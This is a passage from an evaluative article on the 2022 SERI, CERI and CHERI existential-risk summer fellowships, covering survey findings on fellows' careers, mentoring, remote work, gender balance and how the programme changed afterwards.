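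The survey is better evidence about whom the programmes chose. Most fellows had more or less decided on this kind of career before they arrived, so the programmes can't have achieved much by persuading them. If the fellowship made a difference, it more likely did so by giving them skills, contacts or credentials.

Fellows who are new to existential risk seem to change more. The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago reported large shifts that summer among fellows who had not previously known about the subject. They came to think it much more important and said they knew much more about it, and many wrote that they now intended to work on it. The Chicago programme advertised only to the university's own students, and about two-thirds of its fellows were new to existential risk or effective altruism.

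These results are compatible with the joint survey. Chicago used its own questions, and almost anyone who spends a summer on an unfamiliar subject will feel more familiar with it. People can also intend to work on something without thinking it highly likely that they will do so for five years. One reply to the Chicago organiser suggested that CERI, which had far more applicants than places, may have selected more heavily for people who already knew the field.

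CHERI's results suggest some caution about newcomers. The programme had deliberately admitted some, and its fellows' estimates changed more than those at the other programmes, but in both directions. The largest increase came from a CHERI fellow, while four others came to think a career in the field much less likely. Finding out in eight weeks that the work doesn't suit them may be a good outcome for someone, but it doesn't add anyone to the field.

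### What they would have done otherwise

The first questionnaire asked fellows what they would have done without a place. The most common answers across the three programmes were:

- an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism
- research or study on their own
- nothing related to their career, such as a holiday
- a job in effective altruism that did not concern existential risk

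The analyst sorted the written answers into categories and divided each person's vote equally among the options they mentioned. If someone listed three options, each received a third of a vote, even if one was far more likely than the others.

The answers suggest that the programmes changed what many people did that summer, though some fellows would have done similar work anyway. Several of those who planned independent research mentioned grants from people distributing money for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed that November, so applicants in later years may not have had the same alternatives.

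Fellows also described the careers they were considering. Research was the most common answer, often starting with a PhD. Technical work on AI alignment came second, and building the existential risk and effective altruism communities came third. SERI's fellows seemed less likely than the others to mention research in general and more likely to name something specific. The organisers did not ask this question again at the end, which the analyst regretted.

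Fellows were asked twice which existential risks were the greatest. AI was well ahead both times, and climate change fell over the summer. The survey can't show whether fellows changed their minds because of something they learned or because they picked up the views of the people around them.

### Did they become better researchers?

Fellows rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project lasting at least a year, such as a research master's degree or a PhD. The average hardly changed. Many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so. The analyst thought the large drops might be a sign of demotivation or burnout. The organisers also asked about entrepreneurial projects, such as starting a charity or running a conference. Fellows began less comfortable with these than with research, but in all three programmes their comfort with them grew more.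 Young people who get through a demanding summer may feel a bit more capable in general.

Fellows were more positive when the organisers asked about skills directly. They rated their improvement at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant the improvement they would expect from an academic research internship of similar length. They also counted learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the programme, along with networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs.

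A reader of the results found it odd that fellows said they had learned to do research but didn't feel any more comfortable doing it, and wondered if most had been comfortable already. The analyst agreed that this was confusing and offered two kinds of explanation. Fellows may have improved without feeling it, perhaps because they had learned how hard research is. Or they may not have improved much but wanted to believe they had, and either had a low opinion of academic internships or had never done one and were guessing.

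The figures are less contradictory than they look. An average of 5.7 is close to 5.5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10, and so close to what people with no strong view would give. Fellows who picked the most valuable parts of the programme were comparing those parts with each other, so learning to do research could come near the top even if they learned only a modest amount. The comfort question was also about a project at least five times as long as the one they had just done, and ten weeks of research may well make a year of it look harder.

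The reader and the analyst agreed that settling the question required measuring skill without relying on fellows' own ratings, most easily by asking their mentors. Mentors might be generous too, particularly towards fellows they like. An outside researcher could instead mark a short piece of work from the start of the summer and another from the end, without knowing which was which. SERI had no project proposals from its 2022 applicants to use as the first piece, so it would have had to set one.

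### Mentors and project ideas

Almost all the fellows found their mentors friendly. Fellows' ratings of how useful the mentors were were generally good, but seemed to form two groups, one high and one lower. This may mean that some mentors helped a lot and others did not. But the analyst thought the wording of the scale could also have produced the lower group. The organisers had labelled the bottom of the scale "not very useful" instead of the clearer "useless", so a fellow who took the label literally might have given a low number to a mentor who was of some help.

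SERI and CERI fellows were over-represented among those who gave their mentor 10 out of 10 for both usefulness and friendliness. CHERI's average ratings were slightly lower on both.

In the second questionnaire, fellows divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their mentor and anyone else. Essentially every SERI fellow in the results took less than half the credit, while most CERI fellows took more than half. This fits CERI's practice of choosing mentors to suit each fellow's project. A minority of fellows got their idea mainly from a source other than their mentor, such as an organiser or a published list of questions.

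The difference between SERI and CERI is large enough to take seriously even though it is based on few fellows, but it doesn't show which approach is better. SERI's fellows depended more on other people for their ideas, yet many of them thought very highly of their mentors. Someone running a similar programme should decide whether fellows are there mainly to learn to carry out research or also to learn to choose a question, because SERI's fellows seem to have had less practice at choosing one.

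### Remote and in-person places

Fully remote fellows would have felt comfortable asking an average of four other fellows for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, while the average for everyone else was about ten. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two people from their programme, compared with about five for the others, and felt much less part of a community. On all three measures, fellows who spent only part of the summer together did about as well as those who shared an office throughout.

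These averages combine the three programmes. CERI's fellows nearly all worked in person and lived together in a Cambridge college, and CHERI's nearly all worked partly in person. Most of the fully remote respondents must therefore have come from SERI, so the comparison is partly between SERI and the other two programmes. SERI had the largest cohort, so the number of fellows available to ask doesn't explain the gap.

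The visa rule in *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* also makes it harder to compare remote and in-person fellows, because it meant the remote group included people who lived many time zones away and might be looking for work in another country. They could have ended up with fewer useful contacts even if SERI had brought them to Berkeley. A fair test would compare remote and in-person fellows who were all eligible for both kinds of place, or assign the places by lottery.

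It is also unclear who counted as remote. SERI classed most of its fellows as remote, but its respondents were split almost evenly between fully remote, partly in person and fully in person. Some remote fellows who travelled to Berkeley for the retreat probably described themselves as partly in person. If so, a few days together may have helped them a lot, or the fellows who made the trip may already have been keener or better connected.

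Even so, remote work is the most likely cause of much of the gap, which is large, appears in all three measures, and is what one would expect among people who rarely meet. The gap matters because networking was among the things fellows valued most. One commenter said that if most of a programme's value comes from networking, anyone who wants to expand it should consider running lots of retreats. The commenter also suggested asking fellows what percentage of the value came from each part of the programme, since ticking a box doesn't show how much a part mattered.

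Fellows enjoyed the summer regardless of format and typically rated it 8 or 9 out of 10. CERI scored about one point higher than the other two, perhaps because its fellows lived and worked together.

### Women, teamwork and lost time

Women made up between 14% and 30% of respondents, depending on the programme. SERI appeared to have the lowest share and CERI the highest, and the shortage was worst in technical AI safety. SERI's figure depends on only a few people. If 21 of its fellows had answered, 14% would be three women, and a fourth would raise the share to 19%. Women who took part enjoyed the programmes as much as men did, felt equally at home and could ask as many people for favours. This suggests that organisers who want more women should look first at recruitment and selection.

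Only a few fellows worked in teams. None of them thought they would have been more productive or had more fun alone, and many who worked alone would have liked to be in a team. The analyst concluded that the programmes should use more teams. That would be easy to try, though people who choose to work together are more likely to enjoy it than people an organiser puts together.

Fellows also estimated how many hours they had lost to organisational problems. One CERI fellow said 200, which is half of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week, and three CHERI fellows gave figures between 30 and 100. All four otherwise seemed fairly happy, so they may have misunderstood the question. The CERI fellow rated the programme 7 out of 10 for enjoyment but only 1 out of 10 for improving their research skills.

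### What people did next

Public sources don't show what any confirmed 2022 fellow did afterwards. Some fellows probably mention the programme on their CVs or online profiles, but a search for these would mostly find people who stayed in the field. SERI could get a much better answer by writing to all 33 fellows. It is too early to check the fellows' predictions about their careers, since someone who took a first job in the field in September 2022 would not complete five years until September 2027.

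The organisers' later work is slightly easier to trace. Sage Bergerson, who arranged time for SERI's fellows to fill in the questionnaires, received $2,500 in March 2023 for five months of part-time research, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Sage Bergerson*. The work was a collaboration with Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, and with researchers at MIT and GovAI, an AI governance research centre. It led to a paper on the "compute divide", the gap in computing power between companies and universities. The paper found that academics were doing a shrinking share of the research that needs the most computing power, which could leave fewer independent people able to scrutinise the largest models.

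The fund's description of the grant mentioned Bergerson's earlier paper for SERI, so the fellowship provided at least a credential. However, that paper came from the 2021 programme. Bergerson had also done a research project at New York University, and might have got the grant without SERI.

Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang went on to run MATS, but it is unclear whether either worked on the 2022 fellowship. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists the second round of MATS among its grants. The assistant organiser who set up the Berkeley office told the Laidlaw Scholars Network that they had learned about leadership, purchasing and managing a budget that summer, but did not describe any later job.

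### The fellowship after 2022

It is unclear whether the fellowship ran in 2023 or 2024, as no public call for either year has been found. The site menu on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists a conference or symposium for every year from 2023 to 2026, but no fellowship after 2021. The 2022 fellowship ran but is missing from the menu, so the lack of later entries isn't evidence that the fellowship stopped.

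The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Postdoctoral Fellowships in Existential Risk* advertised posts starting on 1 September 2023. The postdoctoral fellows would pursue their own research under a faculty member and teach courses on existential risk. This scheme was separate from the summer fellowship and was for researchers who already had doctorates.

By 2025 the fellowship was again for Stanford students only. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative did not mention a stipend in that year's call.

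For 2026 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) offered fellows $8,000, only $500 more than in 2020, although American prices had risen by well over a fifth. Undergraduates and master's students could apply if they would still be at Stanford the following year. Fellows would have desks in Encina Hall, on campus, and would have to attend weekly forums and discussions. After the March deadline, the application page showed 164 active applications, about half as many as SERI received in 2022, when people could apply from anywhere in the world. Neither the number of places nor any account of how the summer went is public.

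After the fellowship returned to campus, SERI no longer had to rent an office in another city, run events across time zones or turn people away from in-person places because of visas, as it had in 2022. But students elsewhere could no longer apply, including those at universities where nobody works on existential risk. SERI has not explained the change. The joint survey gave SERI a reason to prefer in-person places, but money, staff time or Stanford's own priorities could have mattered more.

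The 2026 fellows also had to produce a poster and give a presentation at the end of the summer. If SERI publishes these, their research will be much easier to assess than the 2022 fellows' research.
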